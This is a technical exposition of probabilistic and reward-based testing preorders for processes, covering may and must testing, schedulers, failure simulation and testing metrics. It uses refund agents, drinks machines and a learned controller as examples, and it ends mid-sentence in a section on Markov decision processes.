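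The two have the same traces, so they are may-equivalent. Both can diverge before doing anything visible, so they are also must-equivalent. They differ on the property "if the agent charges the card, it eventually delivers the booking". Van Glabbeek calls this a conditional liveness property. Such a property is defined by two sets of finite traces, C for the condition and G for the good outcome. A process has the property if every complete trace that begins with a trace in C also begins with a trace in G.

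Reward testing can detect the difference. Each step of the test carries a real number, positive for a benefit and negative for a penalty, and the result of a run is the total. In the must version, P is below Q if, for every test and every total that Q can produce, P can produce one at least as low, so Q's worst case is never worse than P's.

For the booking agents, the test gives −1 for c and +1 for g. The first agent either loops forever or performs both actions, and its total is 0 in both cases. The second can also stop after c, so its total can be 0 or −1. Replacing the first agent with the second can therefore do harm, and the reward preorder rules it out.

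Testing for conditional liveness requires both positive and negative rewards. Van Glabbeek proves that tests with only non-negative rewards give the ordinary must preorder, and that tests with only penalties, finitely many in each run, give the preorder for safety. Tests that can combine rewards with finitely many penalties give exactly the preorder for conditional liveness.

Allowing infinitely many penalties makes a further difference for some infinite-state agents, but not for finite-state ones. For example, one agent might make a finite but unbounded number of paid calls and then hang, while another can do the same or make paid calls forever. At −1 per call, every run of the first agent has a finite loss, but the second has a run with a total of −∞.

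Deng and colleagues give a similar example with probabilistic tests, assigning a reward of −1 to an action a and 2 to the action b that follows. Their first process either stays in its initial loop, for a total of 0, or makes a gain. The second can perform a without b and make a loss. In their framework a run collects a reward only when it reaches a success state, so the test cannot reward a and b separately. It takes part in a and then flips a coin. On heads it reaches a state worth −2, and on tails it waits for b and then reaches a state worth 4. If b follows, the expected reward is ½ × (−2) + ½ × 4 = 1, the same as −1 + 2. If b never follows, the expected reward is −1.

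### When negative rewards add nothing

If tests can give negative rewards, the may and must preorders are inverses, meaning that P is below Q in one exactly when Q is below P in the other. This is because every test has a counterpart with the sign of each reward reversed, which turns the best result into the worst. Van Glabbeek proves this, and Deng and colleagues prove it for probabilistic processes. The ordinary preorders lack this symmetry because reversing the sign of a success would give a penalty, which ordinary tests don't have.

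Deng and colleagues' main theorem concerns divergence-free processes with finitely many states and finitely many possible steps from each. For these processes, the must preorder with positive and negative rewards equals the ordinary probabilistic must preorder, which compares worst-case probabilities of success. Van Glabbeek proves the corresponding result for processes without probabilities.

Without divergence, P can be below Q in the ordinary preorder only if, on every test, P can produce every outcome that Q can. Q's worst result then cannot be lower than P's, whatever rewards we attach to the outcomes. With divergence, Q's worst result can be lower. For example, a process D that only loops is below a process that performs a single action a, but if a carries a penalty of 1, D's total is 0 and the other process's total is −1.

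The theorem covers the coin-flip retry loop. Deng and colleagues exclude only processes that can reach a state from which they may take internal steps forever with probability 1, and in the coin-flip loop the probability of still retrying shrinks to 0. The theorem does not cover R, because a scheduler can make every call fail. So if an operator can justify fixed, positive success probabilities for the calls, ordinary probabilistic tests are enough to compare two finite-state agents on penalties as well as rewards. If the retries are nondeterministic and unlimited, the operator also needs tests with penalties.

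## Testing two processes that flip coins

When a process flips coins, a test of it succeeds with some probability. If the process or the test also makes nondeterministic choices, that probability depends on how a scheduler resolves them, so one test on one process can yield several probabilities. Wang Yi and Larsen (1992), in *Testing Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Processes*, extended the may and must preorders to such processes. Test results are probabilities instead of ⊤ and ⊥, and the preorders compare sets of them in the same two ways as before.

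For years, nobody had found a complete set of axioms for the new preorders, or a way to characterise them in terms of the processes themselves, as trace inclusion does for ordinary may testing.

Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues (2007) describe some earlier partial answers. Segala characterised versions of the preorders in which a test has many success signals, and Jonsson, Ho-Stuart and Wang Yi characterised versions in which tests give rewards but cannot flip coins. *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes* (Deng, van Glabbeek, Hennessy and Morgan, 2008) solved both problems for finite processes, which have no loops and therefore always stop.

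### Steps that lead to distributions

In a probabilistic labelled transition system, each step leads from a state to a probability distribution over states. For example, the step "open a case" might take the refund agent to a lenient state or a strict state, each with probability 1/2. A state can have several steps, even with the same label, and the model gives no probabilities for the choice between them. An ordinary process is the special case in which every step leads to a single state with probability 1.

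Each kind of choice has its own symbol. In P ⊓ Q the process chooses internally, and in P □ Q the environment chooses. P ₚ⊕ Q behaves as P with probability p and as Q with probability 1 − p.

Earlier attempts to combine all three in CSP had problems with timing. In a version from the 1990s, an internal choice could depend on the result of a coin flip that had not happened yet. The 2008 paper avoids this by attaching each distribution to a step. In a.(P ₚ⊕ Q), the coin lands as the process performs a, so no choice made before a can depend on its result.

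### From resolutions to outcome sets

A test and a process running in parallel can have both nondeterministic choices and coin flips. A scheduler settles the nondeterministic choices, leaving a purely probabilistic process, called a resolution, in which the test has a single probability of success.

In their work on real-valued rewards, Deng and colleagues define a resolution by matching each of its states to a state of the original pair. The two must start in the same way, and every step of the resolution must correspond to a step of the original with the same label and probabilities. The resolution can stop only where the original has to stop, so a scheduler can't make a test fail by refusing to move. Several states of the resolution may match one original state. A scheduler can therefore choose differently when it reaches the same state by another route, and it can also choose at random.

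The outcome set contains the success probability of each resolution. For finite processes we can calculate it by working backwards from the end:

- A success state has the outcome set {1}.
- A state that is stuck without success has the outcome set {0}.
- If several steps are possible, the outcome set contains all the outcomes that any of them can lead to.
- After a coin flip, we pick one outcome for each way the coin can land and take the weighted average. The outcome set contains every average we can form like this.

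Here is a small example from Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues (2007), in *Remarks on Testing Probabilistic Processes*, with drinks in place of their letters. A machine offers tea, coffee and water. With probability 1/4 the test asks for soup, which the machine doesn't have, so the pair is stuck and the outcome is 0. With probability 3/4 the test accepts either tea or coffee and succeeds only after coffee. Which of those two drinks it gets is a nondeterministic choice, so the outcomes here are 0 and 1. The outcome set is

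¼ · {0} + ¾ · {0, 1} = {0, ¾}.

The calculation leaves out schedulers that flip their own coins. If we include them, every number between 0 and 3/4 is also an outcome, but the lowest and highest outcomes stay the same.

### Comparing the worst and best outcomes

The probabilistic may and must preorders apply the Hoare and Smyth orderings to outcome sets. P is below Q in the may preorder if, on every test, for each outcome of P, Q has an outcome at least as high. P is below Q in the must preorder if, on every test, for each outcome of Q, P has an outcome at least as low.

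For finite processes the comparisons reduce to two numbers per test. Suppose each outcome of P has an outcome of Q at least as high. Then this is true of P's highest outcome, so P's maximum is no higher than Q's. Conversely, if P's maximum is no higher than Q's, then Q's highest outcome matches or exceeds every outcome of P. The may preorder therefore compares maxima. By the same argument with the lowest outcomes, the must preorder compares minima:

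- P is below Q in the may preorder exactly when max(T, P) ≤ max(T, Q) for every test T.
- P is below Q in the must preorder exactly when min(T, P) ≤ min(T, Q) for every test T.

The argument requires a highest and a lowest outcome, which every finite set of outcomes has. An infinite set such as {½, ¾, ⅞, …} gets as close to 1 as we like but has no highest member. A process whose only outcome is 1 would not be below a process with these outcomes in the Hoare ordering, although the least upper bound is 1 for both. *Trace and Testing Metrics on Nondeterministic Probabilistic Processes* (2018) avoids this issue by defining the preorders through least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds.

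### Two refund agents and one test

The main example in the 2008 paper consists of two processes and a test:

P = a.((b.d □ c.e) ½⊕ (b.f □ c.g))

Q = a.((b.d □ c.g) ½⊕ (b.f □ c.e))

T = a.((b.d.ω ½⊕ c.e.ω) ⊓ (b.f.ω ½⊕ c.g.ω))

We can think of P and Q as two refund agents. The action a opens a case. The customer then asks for a refund (b) or a replacement (c). The agent can approve the refund (d), approve the replacement (e), refuse the refund (f) or refuse the replacement (g). Each agent flips a fair coin as it opens the case, and the result determines how it will answer either request.

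| Agent | Coin | Answer to a refund request | Answer to a replacement request |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | heads | approves | approves |
| P | tails | refuses | refuses |
| Q | heads | approves | refuses |
| Q | tails | refuses | approves |

P is either lenient or strict about everything, while Q always approves one kind of request and refuses the other. A customer makes only one request per case, and either kind has a 1/2 chance of approval from either agent. An operator who compared approval rates in the two agents' logs would find no difference. In the 1990s, several researchers, including Jou and Smolka, defined equivalences based on the probabilities of traces and failures, which can't distinguish P from Q either.

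The test T opens a case and then chooses nondeterministically between an approval branch and a refusal branch. In either branch, it flips a fair coin to decide which request to make. It succeeds if the agent approves in the approval branch or refuses in the refusal branch. The probability of success depends on the branch and on how the agent's coin landed.

| Agent and coin | Approval branch | Refusal branch |
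|---|---|---|
| P, heads | 1 | 0 |
| P, tails | 0 | 1 |
| Q, heads | ½ | ½ |
| Q, tails | ½ | ½ |

When P's coin lands heads, P approves whatever the customer asks for, so the approval branch always succeeds and the refusal branch never does. When it lands tails, the results are the other way round. The outcomes are 0 and 1 in both cases, and we average one from each:

outcomes of T on P = ½ · {0, 1} + ½ · {0, 1} = {0, ½, 1}.

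The outcome is 1 if the scheduler takes the approval branch after heads and the refusal branch after tails. It is 0 if the scheduler does the opposite, and 1/2 if it takes the same branch both times. (The outcomes 0 and 1 assume a scheduler that knows how the agent's coin landed, which is open to objection.)

With Q, whichever way the agent's coin landed, one request leads to approval and the other to refusal. The test's own coin picks the request, so each branch succeeds half the time:

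outcomes of T on Q = ½ · {½} + ½ · {½} = {½}.

P's maximum is 1 and Q's is 1/2, so P is not below Q in the may preorder. Q's minimum is 1/2 and P's is 0, so Q is not below P in the must preorder. T does not show whether Q is below P in the may preorder, or whether P is below Q in the must preorder.

A second test rules those out as well. We change the branches of T so that one succeeds if the agent approves a refund or refuses a replacement, and the other succeeds if the agent refuses a refund or approves a replacement. Each branch exactly matches one of Q's two states, so Q now has the outcomes {0, ½, 1} and P has only {½}. Neither agent is below the other in either preorder, so an operator can't replace one with the other and be sure that every test result will carry over.

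### Coin-flipping tests on ordinary processes

Tests that flip coins can also distinguish processes that make no probabilistic choices. Suppose three drinks machines each take payment and deliver coffee or tea, but differ in who chooses the drink and when. The test flips a coin as it pays, then accepts only coffee on heads and only tea on tails. It succeeds if it gets the drink it accepts.

| Machine | Outcome set |
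|---|---|
| The customer chooses after paying: a.(b □ c) | {1} |
| The machine chooses after taking the coin: a.(b ⊓ c) | {0, ½, 1} |
| The machine chooses before or while taking the coin: a.b ⊓ a.c | {½} |

If the machine chooses before the test flips its coin, the choice can't depend on the result, so the drinks match half the time. If it chooses after the flip, the worst scheduler always picks the wrong drink and the best always picks the right one.

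All three machines have the same traces, so they are equivalent in the ordinary may preorder. When the tests can flip coins, the early-choosing machine's maximum probability of passing is 1/2 and the others' is 1, so trace inclusion no longer guarantees that one process is below another. The two machines that choose for themselves are also equivalent in the ordinary must preorder, but with coin-flipping tests their minimum probabilities of passing are 0 and 1/2.

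Coin flips also break other laws of ordinary testing, such as the law that offering two copies of a process side by side (P □ P) is equivalent to offering one. Suppose P offers coffee with probability 1/2 and tea otherwise. A customer who wants coffee gets it from P with probability 1/2, but from P □ P with probability 3/4, because the two copies flip their coins independently and only one needs to offer coffee.

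P ⊓ Q is still below P ₚ⊕ Q in the must preorder for every p, so a coin flip can implement a choice that a specification leaves open. Each outcome of the coin flip is a weighted average of an outcome of P and an outcome of Q, and an average can't be lower than the smaller of the two. A specification can therefore be written as "approve or refer to a human" without probabilities, and a policy that chooses between the two at random meets it.

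### Simulation and failure simulation

The characterisation of the may preorder uses simulation, in which one process matches another step by step. A simulation relates each state s of one process to a distribution Θ over the states of the other. If s can reach a distribution Δ by performing an action, then Θ must be able to reach a distribution Θ′ that matches Δ by performing the same action. Θ can also take internal steps before and after the action, and it can match an internal step of s by taking no step.

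Two distributions Δ and Θ′ match if we can split both into pieces with the same probabilities, where each piece of Δ is a single state and the simulation relates it to the corresponding piece of Θ′. We may split one state into several pieces and match each differently. For example, a state with probability 1/2 can become two pieces of probability 1/4.

P is below Q in the *simulation preorder* if Q can simulate P, perhaps after taking some internal steps. In the refund example, P is in its lenient state with probability 1/2 after opening a case. This state can approve either a refund or a replacement, so Q's matching distribution must consist entirely of states that can also approve either one. Q has no such state, so Q cannot simulate P.

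The must preorder also has to account for refusals. A *failure simulation* is a simulation with one more condition. If s can take no internal step and can perform no action in a set X, then Θ must be able to reach, by internal steps alone, a distribution in which no state can take an internal step or perform an action in X. P is below Q in the failure simulation preorder if P, perhaps after some internal steps, can failure-simulate Q. This is the reverse of the direction for simulation, just as inclusion of failures runs the opposite way to inclusion of traces.

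A machine that lets the customer choose between coffee and tea can simulate one that offers only coffee. It cannot failure-simulate the coffee-only machine, because that machine refuses tea and the first machine never does.

A coin flip can implement an internal choice because states can be split. Let S = approve ⊓ refer, and let the policy approve with probability 0.7 and refer otherwise. We split S into pieces of probability 0.7 and 0.3. The larger piece takes an internal step to "approve" and the smaller one to "refer". S then reaches exactly the policy's distribution, so it can failure-simulate the policy.

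The main theorem of the 2008 paper is that, for finite processes, the may preorder equals the simulation preorder and the must preorder equals the failure simulation preorder. We can therefore prove that P is below Q by giving one relation and checking its conditions, without considering every test. A single test is enough to prove that P is not below Q, as we did with T.

Simulation implies the may preorder. If Q can simulate P, then Q running with a test T can simulate P running with T. The best scheduler for P and T has a counterpart for Q and T that does at least as well, so Q's maximum is at least as high as P's. The proof for must testing is similar, except that each run has to be followed only until it reaches success, because later internal steps could otherwise leave the success state and lower the minimum.

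The theorem also holds outside this setting. Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues (2009), in *Testing finitary probabilistic processes*, extended both characterisations to processes with recursion and divergence. Deng and Tiu (2012), in *Characterisations of Testing Preorders for a Finite Probabilistic π-Calculus*, proved them for processes that can send each other the names of communication channels. All but one of the weak simulations they considered for these processes make more distinctions than tests can.

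Complete sets of axioms for both preorders solve the other open problem, though they cover only finite processes. The may preorder needs four inequalities in addition to the equations common to both. The must preorder needs a more complicated template for infinitely many axioms, because internal and external choice no longer distribute over each other.

### How a formula becomes a test

It is harder to show that the testing preorders imply the simulations. We have to show that whenever a simulation is missing, some test detects the difference. The proof goes through a small logic with four main kinds of formula:

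- ref(X) says that the process can reach a point where it refuses every action in X.
- ⟨a⟩φ says that it can perform a and then satisfy φ.
- φ ∧ ψ says that it satisfies both φ and ψ.
- φ ₚ⊕ ψ says that it can reach a distribution made up of a part with probability p that satisfies φ and a part with probability 1 − p that satisfies ψ.

Every finite process has a *characteristic formula*, which describes all its steps, coin flips and refusals. Any process that satisfies the characteristic formula of Q can failure-simulate Q. The same method works for may testing if the formula leaves out ref(X), the part that describes refusals.

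Each formula has a *characteristic test* and a target. In this part of the proof, a test can have several success signals, so an outcome is a list of probabilities, one for each signal. A process satisfies the formula exactly when applying the test to it can give an outcome that is no higher than the target on any signal.

For ref(X), the test offers every action in X and succeeds if one of them happens. Its target is 0 because the process can refuse all of X exactly when some resolution makes the test's probability of success 0.

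For ⟨a⟩φ, the test can either give a new signal or take part in the action a and continue with the test for φ. The target for the new signal is 0, so a process can meet that target only by performing a.

For φ ∧ ψ, the test flips a coin and runs either the test for φ or the test for ψ. The two tests use different signals, so a good result on one can't hide a bad result on the other.

The test for φ ₚ⊕ ψ makes a nondeterministic choice between the tests for φ and ψ, then flips a fair coin. On heads it runs the chosen test, and on tails it gives a signal specific to that choice and stops. If the scheduler chooses the test for φ with probability q, the signal for φ has probability q/2. The targets for the two signals are p/2 and (1 − p)/2, which together force q to equal p.

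Suppose P is below Q in the must preorder. Q satisfies its own characteristic formula, so the characteristic test has an outcome on Q that meets the target. By the Smyth ordering, P has an outcome at least as low on every signal, and this outcome also meets the target. P therefore satisfies Q's characteristic formula and can failure-simulate Q. An earlier theorem shows that, for finite processes, tests with many signals give the same preorders as tests with one, so the conclusion also holds for ordinary probabilistic tests.

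The characteristic formula for the refund agent P says partly that, after opening a case, the agent has probability 1/2 of reaching a state where it can approve a refund and can also approve a replacement. Q does not satisfy this. The construction would turn this part of the formula into a test that separates P from Q, although T is much simpler.

### Must-refinement narrows the range of outcomes

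For finite probabilistic processes, if P is below Q in the must preorder, then Q is below P in the may preorder, as with ordinary processes that cannot diverge. Deng and colleagues prove this in *Remarks on Testing Probabilistic Processes*. They build an opposite test from any test T. The opposite test runs T and can report success at any point, but may end without success once T has succeeded.

The lowest outcome of the opposite test is 1 minus the highest outcome of T. If P is below Q in the must preorder, then P's minimum on the opposite test is no higher than Q's:

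1 − max(T, P) ≤ 1 − max(T, Q), so max(T, Q) ≤ max(T, P).

This holds for every T, so Q is below P in the may preorder.

Combining this with the comparison of minima gives

min(T, P) ≤ min(T, Q) ≤ max(T, Q) ≤ max(T, P).

So on every test, Q's outcomes lie within the range of P's, and in this precise sense P contains Q. For example, the late-choosing drinks machine contains the early-choosing one. On the test above, the late-choosing machine's outcomes are {0, ½, 1} and the early-choosing machine's are {½}.

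The converse still fails, because the machine that lets the customer choose and the one that chooses after taking the coin are equivalent in the probabilistic may preorder but not in the must preorder.

### Passing with probability at least 0.95

A test with outcomes between 0 and 1 needs a pass mark. Deng and colleagues allow any set of outcomes to count as a pass, provided that every outcome better than a passing one also passes. One such set contains all the probabilities from 0.95 up. With this pass mark:

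- An agent may pass T if its maximum outcome is at least 0.95, so some scheduler gives the test that much chance of success.
- An agent must pass T if its minimum outcome is at least 0.95, so every scheduler does.

An operator can use only the must version as a guarantee, because it holds however the choices without modeled probabilities are settled, including those made by users and other systems. The may version means only that the agent reaches 0.95 if these choices are settled favorably.

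Both preorders preserve passes at every pass mark. For example, if agent A is below agent B in the must preorder, and A must pass test T with probability at least 0.95, then so must B. The must preorder can equivalently be defined by saying that A is below B exactly when, for every test and every pass mark, B must pass if A must.

The guarantee depends heavily on which choices the model treats as random. Suppose an agent always handles routine cases correctly and handles disputed ones correctly with probability 1/2. If the test draws routine cases with probability 0.9, there is one outcome:

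0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

The agent must pass at 0.95. If the test leaves the kind of case as a nondeterministic choice, the same agent has outcomes 0.5 and 1, so it only may pass. The first result holds only while disputed cases make up at most a tenth of the total. The second test guarantees at least 0.5 for any mix of cases, including one made up entirely of disputes.

For safety, the operator wants an upper bound on the outcome rather than a lower one. Suppose a test raises an alarm at an unauthorised refund, and A's maximum outcome on that test is 0.01. If A is below B in the must preorder and both are finite, B's outcomes lie within A's range, so B's maximum is also at most 0.01.

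An operator can also write the threshold into a specification and compare a policy with that, instead of with an older agent. Let

S = (finish ₀.₉₅⊕ stop) ⊓ finish,

where "stop" does nothing further. S makes an internal choice between finishing with probability 0.95 and finishing for certain. Consider a policy that finishes with probability 0.97 and otherwise stops. S can match it by splitting its internal choice, with a share of 0.6 going to the first option and 0.4 to the second, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.97. The same method works for any probability between 0.95 and 1, so S is below all such policies in the must preorder. A policy that finishes with probability 0.9 does not meet the specification. On the test that waits for "finish", its only outcome is 0.9, while the minimum for S is 0.95.

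The preorders, however, allow no margin of error. If B's minimum is lower than A's by 0.001 on a single test, A is not below B. *Trace and Testing Metrics on Nondeterministic Probabilistic Processes* therefore also defines distances between processes, based on differences in their highest or lowest success probabilities. If an operator can show that replacing A with B lowers the minimum by at most 0.02 on any test, then B passes with probability at least 0.93 whenever A passes with probability at least 0.95.

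## What changes when the tester can see the coin

On the test T, the refund agent P has the outcomes 0, ½ and 1, and Q has only ½. The outcomes 0 and 1 occur only if the scheduler chooses the test's branch based on how P's coin landed. The standard definition permits this because the scheduler sees the whole state of the process and the test, although a customer sees only that the agent has opened a case.

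### Repeating the calculation with a blind choice

Suppose instead that the scheduler has to pick the branch without knowing how P's coin landed. (Deng and colleagues do not make this calculation. It is our own.) The approval branch succeeds when P is lenient and the refusal branch when P is strict, so we get

approval branch: ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

refusal branch: ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½

If the scheduler chooses at random and takes the approval branch with probability q, the outcome is still q · ½ + (1 − q) · ½ = ½. Every outcome of T on P is now ½, as on Q, so T no longer separates the two agents.

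No other test separates them either. A blind scheduler picks the request independently of the coin, and each agent approves either kind of request with probability ½. The agents differ only in how their answer to a refund request relates to their answer to a replacement request, and no run contains both. If they accepted two requests per case, even a blind test could separate them, because P would give both requests the same answer and Q would not.

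### Schedulers that cannot see private choices

*Testing Probabilistic Processes* (Georgievska and Andova, 2009) describes a machine that flips a fair coin and gives the user a prize for guessing the result by pressing "head" or "tail". The user's chance of winning is ½, but the standard theory gives the outcomes 0, ½ and 1, because a scheduler can base the guess on the coin. If the machine flips after the guess, the theory gives only ½. It therefore distinguishes the two machines, even though no user could tell them apart.

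Their remedy attaches a symbolic weight to each action. When the user can press h or t, pressing h has the weight h/(h + t) and pressing t has the weight t/(h + t), where h and t stand for any positive numbers. The weights do not depend on the coin, so the guessing test gives

½ · h/(h + t) + ½ · t/(h + t) = ½.

Two processes are equivalent if every test gives the same formula on both. Georgievska and Andova prove that this happens exactly when, after the same observations, the two processes offer each possible menu of actions with the same probability. P and Q meet this condition. Both offer the two kinds of request once the case is open, and after either request both offer approval or refusal with probability ½ each. The method is limited because it assumes the tester can see the menu and because its model has no internal choices without probabilities.

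Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2007), in *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler*, keep such choices and restrict the scheduler instead. Their concern is security. In one example, a receiver secretly picks one of two senders at random and then sends the signal "ok", which either of two attackers can pick up. A standard scheduler can pass the signal to one attacker if the receiver picked the first sender and to the other attacker if it picked the second. Which attacker gets the signal then reveals the sender, although the signal is the same in both cases.

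In this calculus, a scheduler can refer to the parts of a process only by their labels. If both results of a coin flip carry the same labels, the scheduler has to treat them alike. Under these schedulers, the may and must preorders still hold when the processes are placed inside a larger system, unless they are combined using the CCS choice operator, which causes similar problems in many other theories.

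### Extreme outcomes and copied states

*Revisiting Trace and Testing Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes* (Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti, 2014) makes two criticisms of the standard comparison, one of which is that it considers only the highest and lowest probabilities of passing a test. Suppose a drinks machine decides internally, as it takes the payment, whether to deliver coffee or tea. A second machine has the same two options and can also flip a fair coin between them. The first machine passes a test for coffee with probability 0 or 1, and the second with probability 0, ½ or 1. The extra option only averages the other two, so the machines have the same extremes on every test and the standard theory treats them as equivalent. In the paper's own example, one process passes a test with probability 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and the other with probability 0 or 0.5 only.

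This criticism applies only to deterministic schedulers, which pick a single step in each state. A randomised scheduler can mix steps that have the same label, so it can also get ½ from the first machine by choosing coffee half the time. Randomised schedulers leave the extremes unchanged, so an operator who needs only a guaranteed minimum can ignore the outcomes in between.

The other criticism is more serious for operators. A test that flips a coin as it pays distinguishes the late-choosing drinks machine from the early-choosing one, although the 1984 theory does not. After the flip, the late-choosing machine is in the same state whether the coin selected coffee or tea, yet the scheduler can choose differently in the two cases. In effect, the test has copied the machine's state and run one copy with a coffee customer and the other with a tea customer.

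Similarly, when P flips its coin, it in effect copies the state of T, and the scheduler can pick a different branch in each copy. Bernardo and colleagues show that the standard comparison agrees with the older theories only if the tests are of the same kind as the processes. For example, if the processes never flip coins, the tests must not either.

### Matching every resolution, or one trace at a time

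To address the first criticism, Bernardo and colleagues call two processes equivalent if, on every test, each resolution of either process is matched by a resolution of the other with the same success probability. This definition separates the machine with the extra coin-flip option from the one without it. But it does not address copying, and it distinguishes more processes than the standard comparison does. The two comparisons coincide under randomised schedulers, at least for processes with finitely many steps per action in each state.

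Their second remedy compares, for each test and each trace, the probability that the test succeeds through that trace. The matching resolution may differ from trace to trace. T has four successful traces, one for each kind of request and answer. By our calculation, each has probability 0 or ¼ with both agents, so T does not separate P from Q in this comparison. The late-choosing and early-choosing drinks machines are also equivalent, as in the 1984 theory.

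The drawback of trace-by-trace comparison is that it ignores totals. A single resolution of P can include all four successful traces, for a total of 1, while every resolution of Q includes exactly two, for a total of ½. A pass mark of 0.95 applies to the total, so two agents can be equivalent trace by trace even though only one of them must pass. With a pass mark of ½ on the drinks test, for example, only the early-choosing machine must pass.

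With deterministic schedulers, both remedies also distinguish processes that should be equivalent. Suppose a machine chooses internally between coffee and tea after payment, and we add a coin flip that leads to one of two identical copies of that choice. A scheduler can now pick coffee in one copy and tea in the other, so the coffee test can succeed with probability ½, which was impossible before. Bernardo and colleagues give a similar pair of processes. Their trace-by-trace comparison distinguishes the two, but schedulers that have to choose consistently do not. Randomised schedulers remove this difference too.

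The table shows which comparisons, with deterministic schedulers, treat each pair of machines as equivalent.

| Pair of machines | Extremes only | Every resolution | Trace by trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without an extra coin-flip option | equivalent | different | different |
| Choosing the drink late or early | different | different | equivalent |
| With and without a duplicated state | equivalent | different | different |

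Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti (2013), in *The Spectrum of Strong Behavioral Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes*, consider the motivations for all three approaches reasonable. But for guarantees with a pass mark, the comparison of extremes is the most useful, because it keeps the total probability of success and does not depend on whether schedulers can randomise.

### The case for the stronger scheduler

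The all-seeing scheduler gives a bound that holds whatever the environment knows. Every blind scheduler is also one of the schedulers in the standard definition, so removing the knowledgeable ones can only narrow the range of outcomes:

min over all schedulers ≤ min over blind schedulers ≤ max over blind schedulers ≤ max over all schedulers.

If an agent is guaranteed to pass a test with probability at least 0.95 under the standard definition, that guarantee still holds when users know less. Similarly, Bernardo and colleagues argue that a result meant to be robust to scheduling decisions has to account for the outcomes 0 and 1 in their examples.

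The bound can be very pessimistic. P's guaranteed probability on T is 0, although the probability is ½ when the customer cannot see the coin. The probability would be 0 in practice only if someone who knew the result of each flip steered the customers.

Rankings of agents are less robust than bounds. A version of Q that crashes in a fifth of cases, just after opening them, has 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 as its only outcome on T. This is higher than P's minimum under all schedulers, which is 0, but lower than P's minimum under blind schedulers, which is ½. An operator who chose by the minimum under all schedulers would pick this version of Q, which does worse than P with ordinary customers.

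### A policy whose choice stays hidden until it acts

A learned policy may sample something long before acting on it. For example, an agent might draft a private plan at the start of a case, or an operator might randomly assign the agent one of two prompts. The appropriate scheduler depends on who makes the remaining choices and what they have seen.

Ordinary customers see the agent's visible actions but not its plan, so the scheduler that represents them can use only the visible history. That history includes refusals, so a customer can still react when the agent refuses a refund. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi describe earlier security work with a similar division, in which one scheduler fixes the order of tasks in advance and a second, representing the adversary, observes only what the components communicate.

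An operator can often get the same effect by changing the model of the agent. If the sampled result stays private, we can put the coin flip just before the agent first uses the result. P then becomes

a.(b.(d ½⊕ f) □ c.(e ½⊕ g)),

and so does Q. Even an all-seeing scheduler now has to pick T's branch before the coin lands, so the only outcome is ½. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi prove a law for private choices that supports such changes, provided that the surrounding system does not replicate the process. An agent that samples one plan and reuses it in a thousand cases is not equivalent to one that samples a new plan for each case. Their paper is about security protocols, and applying the law to learned policies is our own step.

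The choice can leak: another agent might read the plan, a tool might receive it in a log, or an attacker might predict the random seed. The all-seeing scheduler is then the right model for the choices these parties make. If the operator samples a lenient or strict prompt once a day, the first few customers can also discover which it is and tell the others. For a public-facing agent, it is reasonable to report the bound for schedulers that see only the visible history, alongside the all-seeing bound, which still holds if the choice leaks.

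### Distances in place of exact comparisons

Both preorders require exact inequalities, which measured probabilities can never establish. Suppose two agents have the same true success probability of 0.97 on a test, and an operator runs each 1,000 times. One might succeed 974 times and the other 966, and the operator could wrongly conclude that the second is worse. As *Trace and Testing Metrics on Nondeterministic Probabilistic Processes* points out, a tiny measurement error can break an exact equivalence, and a failed equivalence does not show how far apart the processes are.

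The paper's testing metrics measure this. For must testing, the distance from a specification S to an implementation I is the largest fall in the guaranteed probability on any test:

d(S, I) = sup over all tests T of max{0, min(T, S) − min(T, I)}.

The distance is 0 exactly when S is below I in the must preorder, and an operator can accept any distance up to a chosen tolerance ε. For unwanted behaviour, the operator compares the highest probabilities instead and requires that the probability for I exceed the probability for S by at most ε. The distance from S to I can differ from the distance from I to S, because improvements add nothing to the distance.

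Tolerances add up over successive upgrades. If each of five upgrades is at most a distance of 0.02 from the version before it, the newest version can be up to 0.10 from the original. The same paper proves a similar rule for components that run together. If replacing one component moves the system by a distance of at most 0.02 and replacing another moves it by at most 0.03, replacing both moves it by at most 0.05.

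The paper also allows the operator to discount tests, for instance by giving longer ones less weight. A discounted distance, however, does not directly bound probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a 20-step test has a weight of about 0.12, so a discounted distance of 0.02 allows the undiscounted probability on that test to fall by up to about 0.16.

Choosing a tolerance still leaves open what the scheduler can observe. The distance between P and Q is 0 with blind schedulers but at least ½ in each direction with all-seeing ones, because T gives a gap of ½ one way and the modified T gives the same gap the other way.

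Estimating a distance is also harder than estimating a single probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 4,600 independent runs are enough to estimate one success probability to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. But the distance covers all tests and, for each test, the worst scheduler. Runs show the gap only on the tests the operator chose and with the choices users made, so the distance can be large even when the observed gap is small.

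A model of the agent can give an upper bound on how far the agent's probability of passing a test is from the model's. Suppose the model has the right structure, the agent makes at most n two-way random choices in a run, and each estimated probability is within δ of the true one. Under any fixed scheduler, the error in each choice changes the probability of success by at most δ, so the agent and the model differ by at most nδ on every test. With five choices per run and an error of at most 0.004 in each, the difference is at most 0.02. If the model guarantees a success probability of 0.97 on a test, the agent guarantees at least 0.95.

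## A learned controller with a fixed random policy

To bound how often an agent will pass a test, we need a model of the agent and its surroundings. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over many trial runs, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross (2025) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability Tr(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. This probability does not depend on how the agent got to s.

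An MDP assigns no probabilities to the agent's choice of action, so that choice is nondeterministic. A stochastic policy π resolves this nondeterminism by giving each action a in each state s a probability π(a | s), which makes π a randomised scheduler for the agent's choices.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

Once we fix the policy, every step has a stated probability. The result is a Markov chain with the transition probabilities

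P^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′).

The sum runs over all actions, because several actions can lead to the same next state.

Suppose a robot at a junction turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Exactly one side is blocked, and it is the left side with probability 0.2. A left turn then reaches the exit with probability 0.8 and a right turn with probability 0.2, so the robot reaches the exit with probability

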